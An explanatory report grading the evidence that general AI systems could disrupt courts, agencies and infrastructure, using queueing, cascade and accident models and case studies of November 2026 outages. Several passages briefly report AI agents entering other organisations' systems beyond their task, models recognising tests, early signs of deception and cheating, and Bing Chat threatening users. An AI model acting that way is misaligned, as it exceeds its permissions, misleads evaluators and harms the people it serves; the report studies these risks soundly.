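# Disruption of decision-making and infrastructure by general AI systems: which risks are concrete and which are speculative

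## What is claimed, and how the evidence can be graded

General AI systems are ones that people can use for many different tasks. They include the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and the products companies build on those models. As this technology has spread, people who study AI risk have warned that the systems could overwhelm or break services and decisions that everyone relies on. The warnings range from courts receiving more claims than they can read to a country losing electricity, and the kind of evidence behind them varies.

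Some of what is claimed has already happened. AI agents have got into other organisations' computer systems, and public bodies in several countries blame AI for surges in requests, though it is mostly unknown how much of the rise AI caused. Researchers know what AI could do to a power station or a waterworks mainly from controlled tests. The largest claims, of long breakdowns across a whole country or beyond, rest on reasoning about conditions that nobody has yet seen.

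### The terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for what this report calls a general AI system. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on that assessment. The term excludes software made for one task, such as a program that only forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, however good its forecasts.

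An AI agent is a general AI system that takes actions through tools, such as browsing, running code or sending messages, with some autonomy. Writers differ on what counts as an agent. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) includes ordinary consumer chatbots, because most can now search the web. This broad definition matters for interpreting the paper's results, because in almost all the cases collected, a chatbot wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand. The data do not yet include software navigating government websites on its own.

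Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure quickly harms many people: power, water, transport, payments, health care and communications. Disruption means the loss or serious delay of a service or decision that people rely on. Locking a hospital's records so that operations have to wait is therefore disruption, but stealing a copy of them is not.

### Four routes to disruption

The simplest route to disruption is overload, in which demand arrives faster than a network or an institution can process it. Schmitz and colleagues report that some German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, and that the courts attributed most of the rise to AI-generated claims. Overload can happen without ill will, since a court can fall behind even if every claimant has a right to be heard.

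Shared dependence is the reliance of many organisations on one supplier, component or model, so that one fault affects them all at once. If a thousand clinics used the same AI model to sort patients' messages, a faulty update from the supplier would misdirect urgent messages at all of them on the same morning, whereas separate systems would fail one at a time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, lists such single points of failure among the systemic risks of AI.

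People can also use AI to break into computer systems, and an AI agent can break in without being told to if that is a step towards its task. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, gave an example of the first kind in an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He said that in late 2025 attackers, allegedly a group sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, in cyberattacks.

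The last route is handing decisions to AI. A benefits officer who has to clear eighty files a day, each with a recommendation from an AI system, may soon approve whatever the system recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, and Bengio and colleagues find early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages it. The damage is harder to notice than a power cut because the office keeps issuing decisions, even though people can no longer count on a person having made them.

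The routes can reinforce one another. An agency overloaded with AI-written requests may buy an AI system to read them, and so hand over decisions to it. If other agencies buy the same product, they all come to depend on it.

### Risk as three questions

To say that any of these is a "risk" is to make several claims at once. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, pulled them apart in a way that risk analysts still use. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, which comes with a likelihood *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk *R* is the whole list of these triplets:

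*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Engineers often use a shorter definition of risk, probability multiplied by consequences, which TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* also gives. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because very different risks can have the same product. A backlog that has a one-in-two chance of occurring each year and costs €2 million comes to €1 million a year, and so does a blackout that has a one-in-10,000 chance and costs €10 billion. A government would prepare for the two quite differently, and most of the argument about AI and disruption concerns unlikely but very costly events like the blackout.

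A risk can be concrete on the first question (what can happen) and speculative on the third (what would follow). For example, an engineer can describe step by step how an AI agent could get into the office network of an electricity company. Estimates of how likely this is depend on incident reports, which are incomplete. The consequences are far less certain. The company might lose a day's email, a town might lose power for an hour, or the fault might spread across a region and last for weeks, depending on the safety equipment, the operators' skill and whether anyone can still run the plant by hand. People who disagree about whether the whole scenario is "proven" or "science fiction" may therefore be answering different questions.

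### Four grades of evidence

The field has no agreed scale for sorting such claims. The one used here is home-made and has four grades:

- Observed: the event happened outside tests, and AI's part in it is established.
- Disputed: the event happened, but AI's part in it is not established.
- Shown in tests: AI did it under controlled conditions.
- Argued: the claim rests on reasoning about conditions not yet seen.

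The grade depends heavily on attribution, the finding that AI caused or materially contributed to an event. In the German court figures, for example, more people may have sued because a benefit rule or the economy changed. Schmitz and colleagues included a case in their collection only if officials or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for the change in demand. That is a sensible filter, but officials can blame AI without having measured its effect. Schmitz and colleagues also charted yearly volumes for 12 services, and only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They accept that their method cannot support causal claims. On that evidence alone, the caseload counts as fact, but the AI explanation should be graded "disputed".

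Tests remove the doubt about AI's part, but a system's performance before release does not reliably predict what it will do, or what harm it will cause, in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". Tests often leave out the difficulties of real work, such as unfamiliar interfaces, and so overstate how well a system would perform. They can also understate its abilities, because some models can now tell a test from real use, and testers could then miss a dangerous ability altogether.

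The grade "argued" covers the widest range of quality. Bommasani and colleagues point out that one can reliably predict, without watching a nuclear weapon explode, that it would cause extensive harm. That prediction rests on well-understood physics, and few arguments about AI have comparable support. An argument that depends on five doubtful steps is weaker than any one of them, yet it would receive the same grade as the nuclear prediction. Claims graded "argued" therefore need further examination.

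This report grades the parts of a claim separately, and the most important parts are mechanism and scale. For example, an AI agent has been observed entering someone else's computer system, but the ability of such agents to stop a national grid has not been observed. The intrusion does not show that the larger claim is true, and it should not be dismissed because the larger claim sounds far-fetched.

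Grades also change, sometimes within months. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues, summarizing the first edition of the international report, listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with unclear but growing evidence. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues counted cybersecurity among the areas with robust empirical evidence. Bengio told Transformer that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". The examples in the interview were early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested in leading models. Those findings move a concern from argued to shown in tests, which is a real change but a smaller one than the remark might suggest.

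### Why "speculative" does not mean "unlikely"

A grade describes how people know about a risk, which is separate from how likely the risk is. The fuller version of Kaplan and Garrick's definition includes both. For each scenario, the analyst draws a curve over all the frequencies with which it might occur, instead of giving a single likelihood. The poorer the evidence, the wider the curve, and a wide curve may be centred on any frequency. Calling a national blackout caused by AI speculative means that its curve is wide.

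If nothing of the kind has ever happened, that is evidence about the risk, and its strength depends on the length of the record. Kaplan and Garrick treated it like any other evidence, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new information. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks two views equally likely. The first is that AI agents will cause a large blackout about once in every ten years of wide use, at a steady rate, and the second is that they never will. If the first view is right, there is still an 82% chance that two years pass without such a blackout. Two years without one therefore lower the probability of the first view only from 50% to 45%. Thirty years without one would lower it to about 5%.

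AI agents have a record much shorter than thirty years, and even that record is weaker evidence than it seems. Kaplan and Garrick estimated how often a turbine fails by pooling the experience of plants "deemed to be similar". This year's agents are not obviously similar to those of two years ago in the respects that matter, because their capabilities have changed so much. A clean record for older agents is hardly evidence about newer ones if the older agents were incapable of the damage in question.

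This is an old problem in engineering. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster. That record helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings.

A claim still needs support. If the absence of past cases never counted against a claim, every catastrophe anyone could imagine would count as a risk indefinitely. Kaplan and Garrick made a related point about critics of nuclear power, who distrusted any risk analysis because it must leave out scenarios nobody had thought of. They agreed that it must, but rejected the critics' conclusion because whatever one does instead of building the reactor also has unimagined scenarios. The worry therefore cannot by itself favour one choice over another.

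### How much evidence policy should wait for

The two sides in this dispute disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, and about who has to produce it. Hardly anyone opposes using evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that two US administrations with sharply different views on regulation have both told federal agencies to base their decisions on it.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not resolve the dilemma.

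There is a serious case for waiting for more evidence before acting. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI models, and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that there are no past data for calibrating a probability of catastrophe from human-level AI, and that governments should not act on speculative estimates. (Kaplan and Garrick took nearly the opposite view of rare events, holding that when there are too few data, probability is all one has.) Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would leave existing rules alone until the marginal risk is clear, meaning the risk AI adds to that of computer systems already in use. Marginal risk is a fair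 test for disruption, since backlogs, break-ins and power cuts all predate AI. Bommasani and colleagues, who are far from opposing regulation, also recommend this test.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is not a representative sample of the risks. Companies disclose selectively. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Effects on society are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so researchers study what they can measure. There is no data on harms that have no precedent. The firms that regulation would affect also produce or fund much of the research. Policy based only on existing evidence will therefore systematically neglect some problems. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

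That last comparison is weaker than the others. Even if an industry demands proof for bad reasons, the proof may still not exist. Bommasani and colleagues, who use the same historical cases, also explicitly say they do not assume AI companies share those industries' motives.

The most useful part of the argument is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. They think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, because such rules produce the missing evidence, and they list 15 of them. One objection is that these rules would burden developers.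 Casper and colleagues reply that the largest firms have already promised to do the most demanding ones. Another is that paperwork leads to stricter law later, and they reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers. They assert that the burden is light but do not measure it, and a small firm might disagree.

Put this way, the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. In a widely cited article that Casper and colleagues criticise, seventeen academics ask for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal". The camps still disagree about whether governments should impose hard limits before the first clear case of harm. Supporters of the precautionary principle would go furthest. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), the principle moves the burden of proof to those who promote a technology, who must show that its benefits justify its spread.

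Whether officials can wait for good data before acting probably depends on the type of disruption. Overload builds up over months, and officials can count it as it grows. Schmitz and colleagues find that governments can usually stop it fairly quickly with fees or limits on requests, though these measures burden people who need the service. Waiting is therefore tolerable for overload. For attacks on a power grid, there might be no conclusive evidence that AI agents can cause a national blackout until they have caused one.

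## Theory: how overload and shared dependence cause failures

If a court receives 10% more claims, its cases may take barely any longer or ten times as long, depending mostly on how busy the court already was. Four simple models explain this and the other ways that demand or dependence can make a service fail. The worked examples use invented figures.

### Queues

Queueing theory grew out of Agner Krarup Erlang's models of incoming calls at the Copenhagen telephone exchange. Its simplest model has a single server, who might be a judge. Cases arrive at an average rate of *a* a week, and the judge can finish *s* a week on average. As long as *a* is smaller than *s*, the mean time that a case spends in the system, including both the wait and the handling, is

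*T* = 1 / (*s* − *a*)

Suppose the judge can finish 100 cases a week.

| Cases arriving per week | Mean time in the system | Mean number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 week | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 week | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 110 | no limit | grows by 10 a week |

If a judge can clear 100 cases a week, an increase in arrivals from 90 a week to 99 raises demand by 10% and multiplies the mean time from arrival to decision by ten. At 110 a week, the backlog reaches 520 cases after a year. If arrivals then fell back to 90, the judge would clear only about ten old cases a week and would need another year to catch up.

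The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process) and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that nobody withdraws and that the judge never speeds up or gets help. The result is a long-run average, which the queue would take several years to reach at 99 cases a week, so a court close to its limit can seem to be coping for some time. Real courts have several judges, which keeps waits short until the court is nearer to capacity, but the backlog still grows once cases arrive faster than the judges together can finish them. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how waits grow as a court nears capacity than for predicting any particular court's waiting times.

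Longer cases can cause delays just as more cases do. If each claim takes 10% longer to read, the judge finishes about 91 a week instead of 100. With 90 still arriving each week, the mean time to a decision rises from 0.1 week to 1.1 weeks. Schmitz and colleagues call this qualitative flooding, to distinguish it from a rise in the number of requests, and point out that limiting how many requests a person may send is unlikely to ease it. They also note that many public services run close to capacity, because budgets are tight or because the law requires them to keep overheads low. At those services, even a small increase in workload causes long delays.

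### The decision to file

Demand depends partly on how much trouble it is to make a request. In a model that Schmitz and colleagues take from the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser, who set it out in 1982, a person files when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If *q* is the chance of success, *B* the benefit and *C* the cost of filing, the person files when

*q* × *B* > *C*

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of winning €200, so it is worth €40 on average. If filing takes an evening of paperwork and a trip to the court, which the claimant would pay €60 to avoid, she won't file, but she will if a chatbot reduces the effort to something she would pay only €5 to avoid.

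So do people with much weaker claims. If filing costs €60, only claims with a better than 30% chance of success are worth filing. At €5, the threshold falls to 2.5%, so even a claim with a 3% chance is worth filing.

To combine the two models, suppose 100 people a week could make such a claim, with chances of success spread evenly from zero to 100%. At the old cost about 70 of them file, and at the new cost 97 or 98 do. If a judge can finish 100 cases a week, the mean time from filing to decision rises twelvefold, from 0.03 week to 0.4. Of the 27 or 28 extra claims, four or five succeed. These come from people with good cases whom the paperwork used to put off, so a rise in filings is not simply abuse.

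Individuals rarely do this calculation, and stigma, worry and habit also affect whether they apply. Schmitz and colleagues argue that the model still often describes a whole population well. They cite a pre-AI example from Boston, where an app for requesting city services led to 33% more reports. The model fits businesses even better. Claims management companies, for example, file in bulk for a share of the proceeds, so they calculate the cost of each claim. AI may also raise the other side of the inequality by making an application more complete or persuasive.

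The model predicts increases like those that courts and agencies have reported, but predicting their size requires knowing how many people have claims that were previously not worth making.

### Shared dependence

If ten hospitals buy their records software from ten different suppliers, and each supplier's system fails independently on 1% of days, the chance that all ten hospitals lose access to their records on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If all ten buy from one supplier whose system is also down on 1% of days, they all lose access together on three or four days a year.

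In both cases the ten hospitals together lose an average of 36.5 hospital-days a year. But a hospital without records can send its ambulances to a neighbour only if the neighbour still has its records. When harm rises faster than the number of hospitals affected at once, sharing a supplier increases the total harm even though total downtime is the same.

A shared supplier may be more reliable than separate ones. If its system were down on only 0.2% of days, the average loss would fall by four-fifths, and each hospital would be right to prefer it when considering only itself. But all ten hospitals' systems would still fail together about once every 16 months. No single hospital has much reason to consider the added harm of failing together, since its own records would be more reliable than before.

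The same arithmetic applies to decisions. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is one in ten billion. If all ten follow one AI model with the same error rate, one qualified applicant in ten gets no offer. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) calls this outcome homogenization. In the paper's tests, decision systems that shared training data reliably produced more uniform outcomes. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks), and depended on the method of adaptation. Employers that share an underlying model therefore do not necessarily make the same mistakes, and for most users the errors are probably correlated but not identical.

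Sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even if nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool. Each can use its own judgement or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm, they can still make worse hires overall, because both miss a good candidate whom it underrates. This does not always happen, and its severity is open to dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. Even a small overall loss can be serious for the people whom every employer rejects.

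Shared advice can also cause overload. Suppose 1,000 people have savings at a small bank that holds enough cash to pay 50 of them on any one day. If each customer independently has a 1% chance of withdrawing on a given day, about ten come on a typical day and the bank almost never sees more than 50. If they all follow the same AI model, and it recommends withdrawing on 1% of days, all the withdrawals fall on three or four days a year, when all 1,000 customers come at once. The advice may not become more varied even when crowding harms the people who follow it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded different ones, whereas human players diverged.

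### Cascades between networks

In the hospital example the damage ends with the supplier's customers. In a cascade it goes further, because each failed part withdraws support from others or puts load on them. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled this with two networks that need each other. Network A might be power stations and network B the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer for control, and that computer needs the station for electricity. Within each network, links join the nodes at random. The cascade then runs as follows:

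1. A random share of the stations fails, and the computers that depend on them fail too.
2. These losses break network A into fragments. Only the largest fragment, which still spans the network, keeps working, and stations in the smaller ones shut down.
3. The computers attached to those stations lose power. This breaks up network B, and computers outside its largest fragment stop as well.
4. The stations that relied on those computers fail, and the process goes back to step 2 until a round brings no new losses.

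In the model, a slightly larger initial failure can turn a partial loss into a total one. Suppose each node has four links on average. If 35% of the stations fail at the start, 46% of the system still works at the end. If 40% fail at the start, the working share drops from 60% to 53%, then to 43%, 39% and 36%, and keeps falling until it reaches zero at the fifteenth stage.

If nodes have *k* links on average, the pair collapses once the share of nodes that survive the initial failure falls below 2.4554/*k*, which is 61% when *k* is four. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in a review also called *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, give a threshold of 1/*k* for a network that depends on no other. With four links per node, such a network would keep some connected core until only 25% of its nodes survived. That core would shrink gradually to nothing, whereas the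 coupled pair drops from about 31% working to none at its threshold.

Networks with a few very well-connected hubs usually withstand random failures, because most failures hit minor nodes. Coupling such a network to another removes this protection, because a hub can then depend on a minor node in the other network and fail when that node does.

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003, placing the two networks on a map and attaching each server to the nearest power station. The investigation by UCTE (2004), then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, found that the failures began at 03:01, when a Swiss power line disconnected after current jumped from it to a tree. According to UCTE's *Annual Report 2003*, other lines became overloaded, and at 03:25 another, which had probably sagged in the heat, also discharged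 into a tree and disconnected. The remaining lines into Italy then shut off automatically at almost the same time. Overloaded lines are enough to explain how Italy lost its connection to its neighbours, without any failure of control computers. The blackout is therefore good evidence that cascades happen, but much weaker evidence that failures pass back and forth between two networks as they do in the model.

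### Accidents in complex systems

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow singled out two properties that matter to how accidents unfold in organisations and machines, complexity and tight coupling. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. A system is tightly coupled if its processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives a dam as an example of tight coupling without complexity. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

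Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that defeats its safeguards, even if nobody makes a serious mistake. He called such accidents "normal" because he considered them inevitable, though they may be rare. His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where more than half of the reactor's core melted in 1979. Four things went wrong, three of which had happened before, and the staff could easily have dealt with any one of them separately. Together they produced accurate but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made the situation worse by following their training.

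Extra safety equipment may not help, because it gives the system more parts that can interact. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. By the same reasoning, an AI system installed to monitor a plant could prevent some accidents and cause others.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), the source of the Fermi example, accepts Perrow's diagnosis but finds his conclusion too pessimistic. It argues that Perrow considered only one remedy, adding backups. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling, though this usually makes it less efficient. Other researchers had tried to refute Perrow by pointing to organisations with excellent safety records, such as air traffic control. The paper replies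 that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. Controllers work in separate sectors, and the distance between aircraft gives them time to correct a mistake.

Inevitable accidents also don't make a catastrophe inevitable. In 1984, a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 4,000 people. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None killed that many people, because a disaster on that scale also requires the wrong wind conditions, people living nearby and no warning.

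### Buffers, manual fallbacks and operators

Real networks have batteries, spare capacity and people who can take over, which the cascade model leaves out. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) allows for these by letting only some nodes in each network depend on the other. For example, a control computer with an emergency generator keeps running when its power station fails. If few enough nodes depend on the other network, the collapse is gradual, although failures still pass back and forth. The paper solves one case exactly, in which every node in network B depends on network A. In that case, the collapse becomes gradual once fewer than about 21% of A's nodes depend on B.

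This is less reassuring when geography limits which nodes can link. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) models two networks as square lattices, in which nodes link only to their neighbours. In this model, even slight dependence between the networks makes the collapse abrupt.

All these models leave out how electricity behaves. When a power line fails, its load moves to parallel lines, which may be hundreds of miles away. Communications can also limit failures, because a control centre that detects an overload can cut supply or demand before more lines fail. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, included both effects in simulations of the Polish grid. They repeatedly disabled a random 5% of its 2,383 nodes and varied how many nodes had a communications link.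 With more links, the grid was more likely to still serve at least half of its load, whether the communications equipment had reliable batteries or could fail along with the local power supply. Links did harm only in a version where losing a communications node immediately shut down the generators and customers attached to it. Korkali and colleagues consider that version unrealistic, because industry standards aim to prevent such shutdowns.

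This is a strong argument against the claim that more connection always means more danger. It also suggests that the risk from AI depends on whether infrastructure can keep running without it. A control room that takes advice from an AI system but can run the grid without it is safer. A plant that has to stop whenever the AI service stops is closer to the harmful version, though that design is unusual today.

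A fallback can also be too small. Suppose an agency receives 300 applications a week. Its AI system can process 310, and its staff can process 100 by hand. If the system fails for a week, the agency falls 200 applications behind. Once the system is running again, it can clear only 10 of the backlog each week, so the agency needs 20 weeks to recover. Keeping more staff would shorten the recovery, but the agency may have bought the system so that it could employ fewer people.

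Operators can be too slow. Modern Power Systems (2004), a trade magazine, reports that the inquiry into the Italian blackout named the slow reaction of the Swiss grid's operators as one of two primary causes. A cut in Italy's imports took effect ten minutes after a phone call and was too small to relieve the lines. Such failures have continued. *ENTSO-E publishes final report on Balkans blackout in summer 2024*, from Balkan Green Energy News, reports that vegetation too close to two power lines set off a cascade in June 2024 that involved the grid operators of four countries.

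### What the models leave open

In these models, the dangerous conditions are a service that already runs near capacity, requests that cost almost nothing to make, a supplier that nobody can replace at short notice, and equipment that stops when its control link fails. The mathematics is sound, so the only doubt about a prediction is whether its assumptions fit the court, hospital or grid in question. Engineers and officials can check many of these assumptions, for example by comparing weekly arrivals with the number of cases staff can finish in a week, or by running a plant by hand for a day.

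Models of this kind cannot show that AI caused the conditions. That requires records of what people filed and how they wrote it, and investigations of why particular systems failed.

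## Recent infrastructure outages and what caused them

In July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies around the world. The update affected less than 1% of Windows machines, according to the US Congressional Research Service, as cited by Business Standard. The update did so much damage because many large organisations depended on the same supplier. Ordinary software faults could halt essential services before AI agents were in wide use, so the size of an outage is not evidence that AI caused it.

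Three large outages occurred within five days in November 2026. Microsoft's email service failed on the 12th, US airports stopped departures on the 13th, and the country's largest bank had trouble processing payments on the 16th. According to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, social media users quickly blamed cyberattacks and rogue AI. The FBI's warning on the 13th that criminals were automating intrusions with a tool called ARTEX added to the suspicion. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that the week's events were "not a coincidence". However, Asianet Newsable's *Why Are US Banks Reporting Outages?* (2026) quotes an investor who complained that AI had become "the boogey man" behind every glitch.

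Coincidence is a more plausible explanation than it may seem. If large outages happen independently, about once a fortnight on average, then at least two others will follow one of them within five days slightly more than once a year. If they happen only once a month, such a cluster will occur about every seven years. The timing is therefore weak evidence of a common cause, and the investigations of each failure matter much more.

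### Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November

The Microsoft outage lasted almost 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Most affected users could not open their mailboxes. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports problems in 74 countries and territories, based on complaints to the website Downdetector. In Britain, some police forces had trouble with email and online crime reporting, and hospital staff lost access to systems for sharing patient information. Entrepreneur's figure of 450 million people without email is probably too high. It matches the total number of paying commercial users that USBE Online's *Digital Fragility in the Age of AI* (2026) gives for Microsoft, and some of those users kept their service.

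The failure began with a change Microsoft made in July to its gateway servers, which pass users' requests to services such as email. Charles Lamanna, the executive who published the company's first explanation, described the change as a fix that contained a hidden defect. Under certain kinds of traffic, the defect made processes on a server wait for one another until the machine stopped responding. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Lamanna as saying that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while Microsoft had mostly run its load tests on weaker ones. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

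Three conditions then coincided on 12 November. About 15 hours before the outage, the chat and meeting service Teams had switched, as a routine safety measure, to the gateway that also handled email. About 14% of the gateway's server capacity was offline, and North American traffic was reaching its daily peak. Losing 14% of capacity gives each remaining server about 16% more work, not counting the extra Teams traffic.

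As servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system redirected their requests to working servers, which then hit the same defect. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, so each remaining one would have had to carry at least five times its normal share. This was a cascade, like the one among overloaded power lines in the Italian blackout of 2003. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that a separate mechanism that should have contained the failure also failed, and the disruption spread around the world.

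Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. Microsoft's normal tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one made months earlier. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a repair, restart it again and return it to use. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

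Microsoft changed one part of its account, the cause of the missing capacity. Lamanna had attributed it to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes it to planned maintenance. The change has little bearing on AI, but it does show that the evidence comes from the company whose systems failed. According to El Cronista, Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools. On this evidence, the outage was an ordinary software fault. The one open question is why Microsoft needed the July fix, and the answer matters for the indirect explanation discussed below.

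### US air traffic, 13 November

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted nearly all departures for almost five hours, the longest nationwide ground stop since the 11 September 2001 attacks. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, disrupting travel for over 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on the first day but cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working, and Travel Noire (2026) reports that about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

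The problem began at a radio communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a router. The installation led to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded older equipment and made radio and radar data unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres. The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) reports that the new routers were replacing models made in 2001 that should have been retired in 2006.

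On 1 December, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave a House subcommittee the agency's fullest account. A technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line kept the router from configuring itself properly. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, Bedford said the technician forced the change through, which flooded the network with signals over a backup copper line.

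The others involved described the cause differently:

- Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told a Senate subcommittee the next day that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and created a "loop of data". WSOC-TV's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* notes the difference from Bedford's account, which put more weight on the faulty line.
- L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. In a statement that FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes, the company said it had asked the router's maker for a software change.
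- Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's maker, Juniper Networks, had said in November that the device was "functioning exactly as intended". On 1 December it said that it had received no request for a software change.

These accounts may be partly compatible. A faulty line could have kept the router from configuring itself, and a badly configured router could have flooded older equipment with messages it handled poorly. The parties disagree more sharply about who was to blame, and all of them have money at stake. The FAA pays L3Harris roughly $1 billion to run the network, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's shares fell 4.5% on the Monday after the failure, and the government was asking Congress for another $50 billion to modernise air traffic control.

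Some of the evidence is also missing or in dispute. Duffy said L3Harris had refused to hand over network logs, but the company said officials had been able to see them at its headquarters since 14 November. Bedford said the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had brought down the network when 68 earlier ones had not. Duffy has asked for an independent investigation, which might answer her question.

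None of these accounts involves AI. The network had a similar accident in 2009, when a technician from Harris (later L3Harris) misconfigured a router during a move to fibre and disrupted 129 air traffic facilities, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Ground Stop*. In 2023, contract workers deleted critical files from another FAA system and halted departures nationwide, and many people again feared a cyberattack. The evidence puts the 2026 ground stop outside all the AI grades, including "disputed", because the parties disagree only about which ordinary fault caused it.

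### JPMorgan Chase, 16 November

Customers of JPMorgan Chase began reporting problems at 11:30 Eastern Time, according to Hammer's *JPMorgan-Panne löst Bankenstörung in den USA aus!* (2026). Transactions were back to normal by about 18:30, according to Jagran Josh's *US Bank Outage 2026* (2026), so the disruption lasted about seven hours. Some people could not use their cash cards or complete transactions at branches. The bank maintained that customers still had access to their money and that some transactions were only taking longer than usual.

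Customers of other banks also noticed delays, mainly when sending money to Chase accounts or receiving money from them, although their own banks' systems were working. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* reports that Zelle, a payment service that several large banks own, was working too. The fault at Chase slowed these payments because a transfer between banks needs both banks' systems to work.

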